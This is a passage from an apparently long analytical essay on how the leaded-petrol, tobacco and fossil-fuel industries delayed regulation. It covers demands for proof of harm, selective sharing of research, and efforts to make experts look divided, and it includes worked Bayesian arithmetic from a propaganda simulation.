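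The industry also overstated the difficulty of doing without lead. In 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in a car fuelled by a blend containing 30% alcohol, and praised how well the blend prevented knocking. By April 1925 he and his superior, Charles Kettering, were saying that tetraethyl lead was the only material available. Cumming had intended the conference to discuss alternatives, but it ended after less than seven hours without doing so. Alcohol was expensive, so lead did have an advantage, though a smaller one than if the only alternative had been engines that knocked. Leaving out alcohol matters even to an agency that minimises expected loss, because overstating the loss from a restriction raises the probability of harm needed to justify it.

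Officials eventually took the lack of proof of harm as proof that leaded petrol was safe. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop criticising it, on the grounds that it was "entirely safe" for motorists and the public.

Touart's alternative also had a weakness. J. F. Cole, defending leaded petrol in 1975, pointed out that nobody can ever be absolutely certain that a substance is safe. He was right, and requiring conclusive proof of safety is as unreasonable as requiring conclusive proof of harm. When both sides ask for conclusive proof, the status quo continues, and from June 1926 the status quo was leaded petrol.

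### Patterson's challenge

According to Nriagu, American fuel makers were using more than 100,000 tons of lead a year by the early 1950s and more than 270,000 by the early 1970s. He estimates that Americans burned over 6 million tons between 1926 and 1985. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009) gives a lower figure for the early 1970s, 200,000 tons a year emitted from cars.

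Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was the first scientist to challenge Kehoe effectively. While measuring lead isotopes to find the age of the Earth, Patterson noticed far more lead in his samples and reagents than theory predicted. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water to keep out contamination, then measured lead in ancient mummies, deep-sea tuna and layers of Greenland ice. Other laboratories had missed the problem because their own air and instruments were contaminated.

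In a 1965 paper, Patterson argued that the lead levels Kehoe called "normal" were only typical. He estimated that pre-industrial air held 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, compared with about 1 microgram in the cities of the 1960s, a 2,000-fold increase. He also rejected Kehoe's sharp line between poisoned and healthy people, arguing that classical lead poisoning was the extreme end of a continuous range of effects, many of which a doctor could not detect or trace to lead.

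Kehoe was one of the paper's reviewers and recommended publishing it so that readers could see its faults. At Senate hearings in 1966, Edmund Muskie, the subcommittee's chairman, asked him whether medical opinion agreed that lead did no harm below the level of poisoning. Kehoe admitted that few people "would be as certain as I am".

Patterson had shown how much lead people carried but not that this amount made them ill, so he had not met Kehoe's condition. Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the later regulation at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explain that the agency thought Patterson was probably right but chose not to rely on his work. His findings were hard to connect to a particular amount of lead in petrol. The staff also feared that if the industry discredited such a prominent study in court, the regulation would be struck down too. Patterson's main contribution was to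 undermine the assumption that ordinary levels of lead were natural and therefore harmless.

### From proof of harm to risk of harm

The Clean Air Act of 1970 allowed the EPA to restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The agency's first proposal, in February 1972, relied on an equation linking lead in air to lead in blood. Industry and independent scientists both criticised the equation because the studies behind it had not separated air from other sources of lead.

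The agency proposed the regulation again in January 1973, now arguing that petrol was a large and easily reduced part of people's total exposure to lead, and that children were swallowing lead from exhaust that had settled in dirt and dust. This argument did not depend on any single equation. Other departments still opposed the regulation, and Elliot Richardson, the health secretary, wrote that there was "no firm evidence" that lead from petrol harmed the general public. An environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, obtained a court order for a decision within 30 days, and in late November 1973 the EPA issued the final regulation, which would cut the average lead content of petrol in steps to 0.5 grams per gallon over five years.

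Ethyl, DuPont and other companies sued, arguing that the law required proof that lead from petrol alone caused actual harm. Two of the three judges who first heard the case agreed, in effect writing something close to Kehoe's condition into law. Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975) summarises their ruling, under which the agency had to show, on the facts, that car emissions add a measurable amount of lead to the body and that this amount causes a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population.

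The full D.C. Circuit reheard *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* and upheld the regulation in March 1976 by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright, who had dissented from the first ruling, wrote the majority opinion. He reasoned that to endanger is to threaten harm, so a hurricane can endanger a town even if it misses. A law against endangering health therefore lets officials act before anyone is hurt.

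Ethyl's fallback argument was that the harm must at least be probable. Wright rejected any fixed probability threshold. Danger depends on the likelihood of harm and its severity, so a small risk of a great harm can justify a regulation just as a large risk of a lesser harm can. An agency that minimises expected loss reasons in much the same way.

Wright also rejected the demand to judge lead from petrol on its own. He compared this to measuring the effect of the fifteenth sleeping pill swallowed by someone attempting suicide. If air and food each added 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, neither would be dangerous alone, but the total of 60 would be. Considering each source separately would prevent officials from ever regulating any of them, except perhaps leaded paint.

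Wright then explained why scientists could not provide the proof the companies wanted. Emissions had been at their current level for at most 15 to 20 years, while the feared effects might take a lifetime to appear. Scientists could not find an unexposed population for comparison, easily separate petrol from other sources of lead, or ethically give people large doses. Wright wrote that "awaiting certainty will often allow for only reactive, not preventive, regulation."

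The agency still could not act on "hunches or wild guesses". But the judges asked only whether its decision had a rational basis, and did not decide for themselves how harmful leaded petrol was. The ruling therefore allowed the EPA to act on a risk but did not require it to, so it would have had little effect under an administrator who did not want to act.

The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal. In a 1980 case about benzene in workplaces, it rejected a policy of treating any exposure to a carcinogen as unacceptable, because the law required regulators to find a significant risk first. The EPA had made such a finding for lead. Together, the two decisions rule out both Kehoe's demand for proven harm and a ban on anything that might be harmful.

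### The phase-out and the evidence on children

The United States took lead out of petrol partly to protect health and partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers were adopting to meet limits on other pollutants. A 1973 EPA regulation, separate from the health regulation, required petrol stations to supply lead-free fuel for the new cars. Opponents argued that this made the health regulation unnecessary, since leaded petrol would disappear as old cars wore out.

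Bridbord and Hanson reply that the health regulation sped up the change and protected against the possibility that a future converter could tolerate lead. It also gave countries whose cars had no converters a reason to act. These are good arguments, though they come from the people who wrote the regulation. Kehoe's standard may have been easier to defeat in the 1970s because carmakers by then needed unleaded fuel.

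The share of American children aged one to five with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell by 98% between 1976–1980 and 1999–2002. Reductions of lead in food and paint contributed, but Bridbord and Hanson attribute most of the drop to the reduction in petrol, because blood lead closely followed the amount of lead in fuel. Joel Schwartz, who joined the EPA after them, used that relationship to defend the regulation against attempts to reverse it in the 1980s and to argue for removing lead from petrol entirely.

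Herbert Needleman and colleagues linked low lead exposure in children to lower intelligence and worse behaviour, and later studies confirmed the finding despite the lead industry's efforts to discredit it. Researchers have since connected damage to blood levels of 5 micrograms per decilitre and below, about a sixteenth of the level at which Kehoe began to recognise poisoning in young children.

Scientists could not have found the effects below 10 micrograms before the phase-out, because virtually every American child was above that level and there was nobody to compare them with. The companies had insisted on seeing the harm before giving up leaded fuel, but much of it became visible only once the phase-out had begun.

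Japan was the first country to regulate the lead additive, and Britain lagged behind both Japan and the United States, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium. Most of Europe had phased it out by 2005. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, 96 years after the Washington conference. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* credits the final stage of the phase-out to a partnership led by the United Nations Environment Programme and the World Health Organization.

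### Was the law the real obstacle?

A simpler explanation for the delay than Kehoe's offer is that no federal official had the power to ban leaded petrol. Cumming told the 1925 conference that no federal law gave the Public Health Service authority over interstate shipments of such substances, even if they proved harmful. Bridbord and Hanson agree that no federal agency had a clear mandate before 1970. The D.C. Circuit wrote that Congress "finally set up a legal mechanism" for weighing the evidence on lead only in 1970, when it gave the EPA power to control fuel additives. On this view, better evidence in 1926 would have changed little.

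No law allowed Cumming to impose a ban, but that does not explain why Congress took 45 years to pass such a law. Henderson asked for legislation at the conference. New York's ban shows that local authorities could act without Congress, and the companies had suspended sales under public pressure alone. That pressure faded once newspapers were reporting that the committee had found leaded petrol safe. Ethyl voluntarily accepted the Public Health Service's recommended limit of 3 cubic centimetres of additive per gallon, which removed another reason to legislate.

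The years after 1970 are the best test of whether demands for proof delayed regulation, because the EPA had the legal power to act and the companies still resisted by demanding proof. The regulation took effect in 1976. Part of that six-year wait was the ordinary work of a new agency, but the lawsuit over proof took more than two years. For the period before 1970, nobody can say how much of the delay came from the lack of a law and how much from the reassurance that discouraged anyone from passing one. Some of the uncertainty in 1925 was genuine, because the health experts at the conference had little data on the public.

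### A relative risk of two

Kehoe's standard protected one product, but in the 1990s the tobacco industry tried to establish one that would apply to every study regulators used. In January 1993 the EPA announced that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer and kills about 3,000 American non-smokers a year. Philip Morris then had a public relations firm create The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which campaigned against "junk science" on many subjects so that tobacco would not stand out. The industry also promoted codes of "good epidemiology". Many of their rules, such as keeping proper records, were hard to object to, but the industry also wanted them to include its minimum relative risk of 2, which would have exempted second-hand smoke.

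A relative risk of 2 has a legitimate use as a threshold in lawsuits, where courts often have to decide whether a product more likely than not caused one person's illness. If exposed people get a disease twice as often as others, about half of the cases among them would have happened anyway. For a relative risk RR, the share of exposed cases due to the exposure is (RR − 1)/RR, which passes 50% when RR passes 2. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smokers with lung cancer, warns that even in court the formula gives only a lower bound, so a relative risk below 2 does not show that the exposure probably did not cause the illness.

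Regulators make decisions for a population, so they need to know whether the exposure causes disease and how much. At second-hand smoke's relative risk of about 1.3, the formula attributes about 23% of heart disease among exposed people to the smoke. If 1,000 of them die of it, smoke caused about 230 of the deaths, although it probably did not cause any given one. A regulator can therefore be almost certain that second-hand smoke kills people without knowing whom it killed. Using a cut-off of 2 confuses uncertainty about whether smoke kills people with uncertainty about whom it killed. It also ignores how common the disease is, even though a small relative risk of a common disease can kill far more people than a large relative risk of a rare one.

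Caution about small relative risks is reasonable because modest errors can produce them. For example, if some participants in a study of non-smokers have secretly smoked, and those participants are more likely than the others to live with smokers, second-hand smoke will look more dangerous than it is. Researchers can estimate the size of such errors and check whether studies with different weaknesses agree. A fixed cut-off for relative risk would make regulators ignore any result below it, even after those checks.

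Cigarette companies' lawyers made a broader version of the same demand when they argued that nobody had definitively shown that smoking causes lung cancer. As *Causal thinking and causal language in epidemiology* points out, they knew that such proof is impossible. The cut-off of 2 was more practical because it sounded like a technical convention and some studies could meet it. If the industry had got it into European Union rules, regulators would have had to disregard small risks from any product, even one that millions of people encounter every day.

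## Showing only the favourable results: tobacco

A company that cannot get regulators to raise their standard of proof can still keep regulators' confidence below that standard by controlling which results they see. American cigarette companies began doing this in 1953. They passed on genuine findings by independent scientists that happened to favour cigarettes (selective sharing). They also paid for their own studies and published only the ones that suited them (biased production).

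### The committee and the booklet

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated publication, printed an article called "Cancer by the Carton". The next year doctors at Sloan-Kettering in New York reported that mice developed cancers when painted with cigarette tar, and newspapers across the country carried the story.

That December the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies met the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* dates the meeting to the 14th and names Paul Hahn, president of American Tobacco, as its organiser. The historian Brandt writes in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* that the firm's staff considered attacking researchers personally or assuring everyone that cigarettes were safe, but rejected both ideas as shortsighted. John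 Hill, who ran the firm and had given up smoking for his health, believed the public would see advertising as self-interested, while science had a reputation for being impartial. The staff therefore looked for scientists who doubted the link between smoking and cancer, criticised the statistical methods behind it or had other theories about what caused the disease.

Hill also proposed a research group, which became the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Tobacco Tactics' *Hill & Knowlton* describes the group as a way for the companies to show concern for the public while publicising a scientific controversy. Hill and Knowlton ran the committee for the companies, and C. C. Little, a prominent geneticist, became its scientific head in 1954.

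The companies announced the committee on 4 January 1954 in "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They told readers that the authorities did not agree on the cause of lung cancer and that there was no proof that cigarettes were a cause. They also promised to safeguard smokers' health, support disinterested research and tell the public the results. Because of these promises, the US government put the advertisement first in its list of alleged racketeering acts when it sued the companies decades later.

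In the same year the committee sent a booklet, "A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy", to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses the booklet as its example of selective sharing, because it emphasised favourable research and questioned the rest.

The committee could also choose which questions scientists had the money to study. It supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, whose sound research showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. The companies found his work useful because every other cause of lung cancer made it harder to see how much of the disease was due to cigarettes.

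### Lawyers and the choice of research

The committee later became the Council for Tobacco Research. It had a scientific advisory board of respected researchers, but Bero reports in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that the board did not review everything the council paid for. From 1966 the companies' lawyers made many of the funding decisions directly, and between 1972 and 1991 the council spent at least $14.6 million on "special projects". Lawyers helped to design these projects and distribute the results. Law firms also paid for research themselves, including studies of whether genes, stress or low-protein diets might explain illnesses associated with smoking.

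*Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examined documents from Brown & Williamson and its affiliate British American Tobacco, some of which came from an anonymous source, and concluded that scientific merit played little role in choosing outside projects. In a 1978 memo, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Ernest Pepples, wrote that the council had begun as a public relations effort and that its special projects were designed to find scientists and doctors who might testify for the industry in court or before legislators.

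Lawyers could also hide results, since legal privilege protects some documents from disclosure in lawsuits. In 1986 J. K. Wells, another Brown & Williamson lawyer, advised that British American Tobacco should "cease producing information in Canada, Germany, Brazil and other places" if the information would help people suing the companies.

As second-hand smoke became an issue in the 1970s, the companies used the same methods. Philip Morris bought a German laboratory in 1970 and hired Ragnar Rylander, a Swedish professor, to coordinate it. Rylander reported its findings to executives in the United States, who decided what to release. The laboratory published a study linking green tea to lung cancer, but not studies suggesting that the smoke from the burning end of a cigarette is more toxic than the smoke the smoker inhales.

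Three tobacco companies founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988. From 1989 to 1993 it gave $11.2 million to projects that outside scientists had reviewed, and 70% of those projects examined indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. It gave another $4.0 million to projects that tobacco executives had reviewed. Almost two-thirds of these concerned second-hand smoke, but most measured how much of it people breathed rather than what it did to them. A study the center funded found that good ventilation could keep air clean despite moderate smoking. Industry witnesses cited it before several government agencies until a congressional subcommittee found altered and fabricated data in it. The industry was much less likely to be caught through its choice of topics than through fabricated data.

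Companies can also select data within a study. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama published an influential Japanese study linking second-hand smoke to lung cancer. The industry replied that some of the supposed non-smokers actually smoked, and paid for another study in Japan to support this argument. Covington & Burling, a law firm for the industry, managed the project, and an industry scientist supervised the research. The results were published in 1995 under the name of P. N. Lee, a consultant to the industry, as sole author. The article acknowledged money from "several companies of the tobacco industry". E. Yano, one of the Japanese investigators, had not known of the publication but still had the original data. Yano reported that the article left out data that did not support the industry's argument, and that the full data changed its conclusion.

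### How genuine results can mislead

The historical record does not show how much this selection alone affects what officials believe, because companies combine it with other tactics. Weatherall and colleagues therefore simulated a campaign that uses only selection.

Their scientists choose between options A and B. Option A is known to succeed half the time. Option B succeeds slightly more or slightly less often, for example 55% or 45% of the time. The scientists don't know which, but in the simulation B is always better. Each scientist starts with a random credence that B is better. In every round, those whose credence is above 0.5 try B a fixed number of times and share their results with the scientists they are linked to. The others use A, which gives them no new evidence about B. Everyone updates by Bayes' rule on the results they see, and the rounds continue until every scientist has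 given up on B or passed a credence of 0.99 that it is better.

Policymakers run no experiments. They start with credences below 0.5, hear directly from some of the scientists, and update their credences as the scientists do. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and sends all the policymakers only those in which B failed more often than it succeeded.

B succeeds 55% of the time if it is better and 45% if it is not, so each success multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same number. A study with four successes in ten tries has two more failures than successes, so it divides the odds by about 1.49. This would lower a policymaker's credence from 0.25 to about 0.18. Such results are easy to find, because even when B succeeds 55% of the time, about 26% of ten-try studies come out against it by chance.

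Weatherall and colleagues simulated groups of 4 to 50 scientists running studies of 1 to 1,000 tries, with true success rates for B from 0.51 to 0.7. They averaged 1,000 runs for each combination, leaving out those in which the scientists settled on the wrong answer (at most about a tenth). Without a propagandist, the policymakers reached the truth slightly later than the scientists. With a propagandist, in many of the settings, every scientist passed 0.99 credence in the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite.

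We can see why by counting successes minus failures. On average, a study of ten tries at a 55% success rate has one more success than failures, so each scientist a policymaker listens to contributes one extra success per round. The propagandist's selection adds about 0.79 extra failures per round for each scientist in the field, including those the policymaker never hears from. In a field of 20, that is nearly 16 extra failures per round, so the policymaker would need to hear directly from at least 16 scientists to move towards the truth on average.

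With 100 tries per study instead of ten, only about 13% of studies come out against B, and hearing from two of the 20 scientists would be enough. A larger difference between the options also helps. If B succeeds 70% of the time, fewer than 5% of ten-try studies come out against it. The propagandist therefore does best when both the effect and the typical study are small, as is often the case in research on human health.

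Adding more scientists may not help. If a policymaker has time to listen to only five, enlarging the field from 20 to 50 gives the policymaker no more direct evidence, but it gives the propagandist more than twice as many misleading results to choose from. Weatherall and colleagues found that larger fields often made policymakers' beliefs less accurate. In biased production, the propagandist relies on their own studies instead, so each additional independent scientist makes it harder for them to mislead policymakers.

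Weatherall and colleagues conclude that a company often does better by sharing other people's results than by doing its own research, especially when the field is large and the question is hard. Sharing costs less, and nobody can dismiss the studies as industry science.

How quickly scientists agree also affects how near policymakers get to the truth. Scientists who each talk to only two others agree more slowly than scientists who all talk to each other. Earlier work on the same kind of model found that slower agreement can help scientists avoid settling on a mistake. It can also give the propagandist more rounds to work in. Policymakers ended up nearer the truth with quick agreement when the success rate was 55% and each study had five tries, but with slow agreement when the success rate was 70% and each study had 20 tries.

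Weatherall and colleagues also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result for B and one against it each round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, because the results for B were stronger on average, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had picked two results at random.

### A thousand tiny studies

A company that runs its own studies can choose how large they are. Suppose it can afford 1,000 observations of B, which succeeds 55% of the time, and it wants officials to believe the success rate is 45%. It could run 1,000 studies of one observation each. On average, 550 would succeed and 450 would fail. The full record would then have 100 more successes than failures, so it would favour the true rate over 45% by a factor of (0.55/0.45)^100, or roughly 500 million.

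The company publishes only the 450 failures. Each one is 1.22 times as likely under the false rate as under the true one, and together they favour the false rate by about 10^39 to 1. An official who took them at face value would be more certain of the false rate than anyone could be of the true rate from the full record.

If an official knows that the company ran 1,000 studies and that it publishes every failure, the official can work out from the 450 published failures that the other 550 studies were successes. The official needs to know the total as well as the failures, because if the company had run only 818 studies, a 45% success rate would predict the same 450 failures.

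Weatherall and colleagues found that a propagandist with a fixed budget should always run the smallest studies possible. Here is the arithmetic for 1,000 observations.

| Division of the 1,000 observations | Studies that come out against B, on average | Combined weight of those studies alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 studies of 1 | 450 | 10^39 to 1 against the truth |
| 100 studies of 10 | 26 | about 8 million to 1 against |
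| 10 studies of 100 | 1 or 2 | about 5 to 1 against |
| 1 study of 1,000 | almost always none | nothing to publish |

The top row is an extreme case, since nobody would publish a study of one patient as a trial. But small studies are common for a reason unrelated to industry: scientists need publications, and several small studies yield more papers than one large one. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that funders pay for a few large studies instead, or that scientists pool small ones before publishing, which would leave fewer outlying results for a propagandist to use.

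### If officials are wary

The policymakers in the simulation are easy to fool because they trust the propagandist as much as they trust the scientists. They can also count the same evidence twice, once when a scientist reports it and again when the propagandist does. Weatherall and colleagues defend this double counting as realistic, since repetition makes evidence more persuasive, but they also ran the simulations without it. The results were similar, though the propagandist was weaker, especially against policymakers who listened to many scientists. In the 20-scientist example, a policymaker who never counted a result twice would need to hear from nine scientists instead of 16.

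Wariness could help much more. Suppose 20 scientists each try B ten times, and the propagandist shows an official five of the studies, three with four successes and two with three. Taken at face value, those five studies are evidence of about 17 to 1 against B. If the official knows that there were 20 studies and that the propagandist always shows every unfavourable one, the other 15 must each have had at least five successes. A study with at least five successes is about 1.49 times as likely if B is the better option, so 15 of them favour B by almost 400 to 1. Combined with the five shown, they leave the evidence about 24 to 1 in favour of B.

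Real officials seldom know how many studies exist, and a company that runs its own studies can hide the number. Weatherall and colleagues mention two other defences, which they leave for later work. Officials could look for sources whose results are suspiciously one-sided compared with everyone else's, or they could allow for filtered evidence when they update their beliefs. O'Connor and Weatherall had already found that some sensible-looking ways of discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently polarised.

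### What reviews of passive smoking concluded

Officials often rely on review articles, which summarise many studies, so a biased set of reviews can mislead them even if every original study is sound. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Thirty-nine concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 29 of those.

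BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reports that 94% of the reviews by industry-affiliated authors found no harm, compared with 13% of the other 75. It also describes the first group as 88 times more likely to find no harm, but that misreads an odds ratio. The first percentage is about seven times the second, which is still a very large difference. Across all 106 reviews, 37% found no harm, nearly three times the share among the independent ones.

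The odds ratio comes from a regression that controlled for each review's quality, topic, year and whether it was peer reviewed. Affiliation was the only factor clearly associated with the conclusion. Bero takes this to mean that sponsorship affects conclusions independently of quality, but the estimate for quality was too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect. The analysis also doesn't show whether the money changed the reviewers' minds or the companies sought out people who already agreed with them, as Hill's staff did in 1953. Officials would see the same lopsided set of reviews either way. Three-quarters of the articles did not disclose who had paid for them.

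The industry also used conference proceedings as an outlet. Proceedings from 11 symposia on passive smoking were published between 1965 and 1993. The industry sponsored six of the symposia, and none of the 11 proceedings were peer reviewed. Bero and colleagues found that 46% of symposium articles agreed with the industry that tobacco was not harmful, compared with 20% of a random sample of journal articles.

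The industry accused its opponents of selecting evidence too. It argued that journals prefer statistically significant results, so reviews of published studies would exaggerate the danger. Bero calls this argument invalid because about 20% of the published peer-reviewed articles on passive smoking reported non-significant findings, but that does not show how many such findings remained unpublished. Bero also cites evidence that non-significant results took about two years longer to appear, so at any given time the published record would have leaned somewhat towards harm. Bero's recommendation that reviewers search for unpublished data and update their reviews regularly is a sensible way to deal with that.

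Forster, Bowden and colleagues, in *Public Relations, Science, and Tobacco Harm*, used methods from health research to assess how the research committee reviewed the published studies of tobacco and health between 1954 and 1964. They found its reviewing reasonably comprehensive, responsive and unbiased, which is hard to reconcile with the usual account of the committee.

The committee was therefore not a sham in every respect, but it could review the literature fairly and still publicise it selectively. The propagandist in the simulation also sees every result, and a company needs a good overview of the research to know which parts are useful. The finding concerns the years before lawyers began making many of the funding decisions in 1966. It is good evidence that the committee's staff did not misread the science, but weaker evidence about what the companies told the public.

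### The 2006 ruling

Outsiders learned about most of this selection through lawsuits and leaks. Whistleblowers circulated internal documents in the mid-1990s, and the companies' 1998 settlement with 46 states released millions more pages. The settlement also dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*.

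The US government filed its own lawsuit in September 1999 under the civil provisions of the federal racketeering law. The trial lasted nine months and ended in June 2005. Before it began, the court had penalised Philip Morris over lost evidence. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, eleven senior executives had violated an order to preserve documents, so the court barred them from testifying and made the company pay $2.75 million.

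On 17 August 2006, the judge in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Kessler (2006), ruled that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud consumers in most but not all of the areas the government alleged. The companies had recognised a link between smoking and disease in internal documents while jointly denying it in public. *In Tobacco Conspiracy, Lawyers Were Key* (2006) highlights a passage in which Kessler condemned the lawyers' part in fifty years of deceiving the public. An appeals court unanimously upheld the finding that the companies were liable.

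The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reports that Kessler cleared Liggett, the smallest defendant, and that the Justice Department was disappointed not to get all the remedies it had asked for. The ruling did forbid the American companies from rebuilding their old research bodies in form or function.

Companies can still fund research in other ways. Philip Morris had already started a new grants programme in 2000, and three of its six scientific advisers had links to the dissolved Center for Indoor Air Research. Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues (2024), in *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, counted 166 articles with tobacco industry funding in 2009 and 413 in 2021. China's state tobacco company funded more than a third of the articles they found over the whole period, and chemistry was the most common subject. These counts don't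 measure how many unfavourable results the industry leaves unpublished.

### Habit, culture and money

Regulation might have been slow even without the doubt campaign. Many doctors and legislators smoked, and Weatherall and colleagues accept that habit and political donations may have been enough on their own to delay it. Annual US cigarette sales rose from 369 billion in 1954 to 488 billion in 1961, but the campaign's reassurance may not have caused the rise, because smoking had been growing before the campaign began and the companies were also advertising heavily and promoting filters.

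Some of the early delay also had a good reason. Kessler, though harsh on the companies, found that scientists had not reached a consensus on smoking between 1953 and 1964. The Surgeon General's 1964 report supplied one. It also made selective sharing less useful to the companies, because officials no longer had to judge the whole literature from the articles someone chose to send them.

The seven years between that report and the ban on television advertising are harder to blame on doubt alone. *Conflicts of interest and the role of governments in tobacco control* describes how the industry also influences such decisions through millions of dollars for lobbying and campaigns, access to lawmakers, and jobs for people moving between government and the companies. Such influence can block a law even when every legislator accepts the science.

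The simulation models what policymakers believe but not how they vote, so it cannot separate these explanations. It shows that selection alone could have kept officials doubtful, and the documents show that the companies tried to create doubt. Neither shows how many legislators would have voted differently if they had seen the full record. Doubt and money may also have worked together, because a legislator who wanted to protect a donor or a tobacco-growing district would have found that hard to admit and could instead say that scientists still disagreed.

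## Making experts look divided: climate

Most officials never read the studies. Like the public, they ask whether scientists agree. Rode et al. (2021) explain that people take agreement among climate scientists as a sign of how strong the evidence is, and that this shapes their beliefs, their worry and their support for policy. This shortcut is sensible for anyone who cannot check a climate model, but it lets a company lower officials' credence by making experts look divided, without producing any results of its own.

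Making experts look divided takes very little dissent. Suppose a reader thinks each scientist has a 60% chance of being right about whether fossil fuels are warming the planet, and treats their opinions as independent. Each scientist who says yes multiplies the reader's odds that fossil fuels are warming the planet by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each who says no divides them by 1.5. If 97% of scientists say yes, ten picked at random will all say yes about 74% of the time, and ten yeses multiply the odds by about 58. A news report that quotes one scientist from each side leaves the odds unchanged.

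Real scientists share data and read each other's papers, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than 58 to 1. A balanced report still gives no evidence about which side is right, since a reader who knows that reporters always look for one scientist on each side learns only that at least one dissenter exists. The number of dissenters hardly matters, because the same person can appear in hundreds of reports.

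### The coalition, the plan and the memo

In 1989 oil, coal, electricity and car companies formed the Global Climate Coalition to lobby against limits on emissions. Its technical advisers drafted a primer on the science in 1995, which said that the basis of the greenhouse effect was "well established and cannot be denied" and that the best-known dissenters offered no convincing argument against it. The coalition's operating committee told them to drop the section on the dissenters. The draft became public in 2009 among the papers in a lawsuit. Exxon, a member, also had accurate warming forecasts from its own scientists.

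BP left the coalition before governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997, and Shell and others followed. In April 1998 a group met at the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, to plan a new campaign. The group included people from Exxon, Chevron, the electricity company Southern and several conservative think tanks. They wrote that victory would come when average citizens recognised "uncertainties in climate science" and those uncertainties became conventional wisdom. They proposed to recruit five independent scientists without a long history in the climate debate and train them to talk to the press. New faces would make the dissent appear to be spreading. The New York Times published the plan within weeks, while it was still a proposal.

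Frank Luntz, a Republican pollster, gave similar advice to politicians in a 2002 memo. He told them that voters believed there was no scientific consensus on global warming, and that voters would change their views if they came to think the science was settled. He therefore urged Republicans to "continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". He also wrote that the scientific debate was closing against them. In 2019 he told a Senate committee that he had been wrong and asked politicians to stop using the memo.

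### Petitions and balanced reporting

Petitions make a minority look large by counting names. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) describes an early one, the 1995 Leipzig Declaration, which purported to refute the climate consensus. Many of its 105 signatories worked in fields unrelated to climate, and 12 denied having signed it.

The Oregon Petition of 1998 eventually gathered more than 31,000 names. The organisers mailed it with an article formatted like a paper in the journal of the National Academy of Sciences and a covering letter from Frederick Seitz, a former president of the academy. The academy announced that it had nothing to do with the petition. Anyone with a bachelor's degree in a scientific subject could sign. Roughly ten million Americans qualified, and about 0.3% of them signed. The organisers listed 39 climatologists among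 the signatories. A reader who sees only "31,000 scientists" has no reason to work out the percentage.

Newspapers also made experts look divided, though unintentionally. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied coverage in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002 and found that just over half the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were warming the planet and the view that natural changes explained the warming. Reporters were following a professional rule about fairness that works well for disputes over taxes but not for questions on which most scientists agree. In a 2010 poll, only 52% of Americans said that most scientists believed global warming was occurring.

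### Attacks on individual scientists

A campaign can also weaken the majority by discrediting its members. If an official thinks a scientist is right nine times in ten, the scientist's support for a claim multiplies its odds by 9. If the official comes to suspect the scientist of dishonesty, that support may not change the odds at all.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, concluded in its 1995 assessment that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate. Ben Santer, a climate scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was the lead author of the chapter on the causes of warming. In 1996 the Global Climate Coalition circulated a report accusing the panel of "scientific cleansing". Seitz then wrote in The Wall Street Journal that someone had corrupted peer review by removing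 passages about uncertainty after the scientists had approved the chapter.

Santer had changed the text because governments and reviewers had asked for revisions at a meeting in Madrid, and the panel's rules required the lead authors to respond. The final chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length. The panel's leaders confirmed that Santer had followed the procedure, and about forty scientists signed his reply to the newspaper. Seitz had taken no part in the assessment. To the extent that the accusation worked, it did so because the edits were real and few readers knew the rules.

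In 1991 two psychologists, Claire Ernhart and Sandra Scarr, filed a formal complaint accusing Herbert Needleman of scientific misconduct in a 1979 study. Needleman's research had linked low levels of lead to lower intelligence in children, and both psychologists had examined the data as expert witnesses for companies defending a lawsuit over lead contamination in Utah. Needleman insisted on an open hearing at the University of Pittsburgh, whose board cleared him of misconduct in 1992. Federal investigators also cleared him in 1994, but they found errors in how the paper described the selection of children, and Needleman published a correction. The complaint therefore had some basis, but a letter to the journal could have fixed the errors without a three-year dispute over Needleman's honesty.

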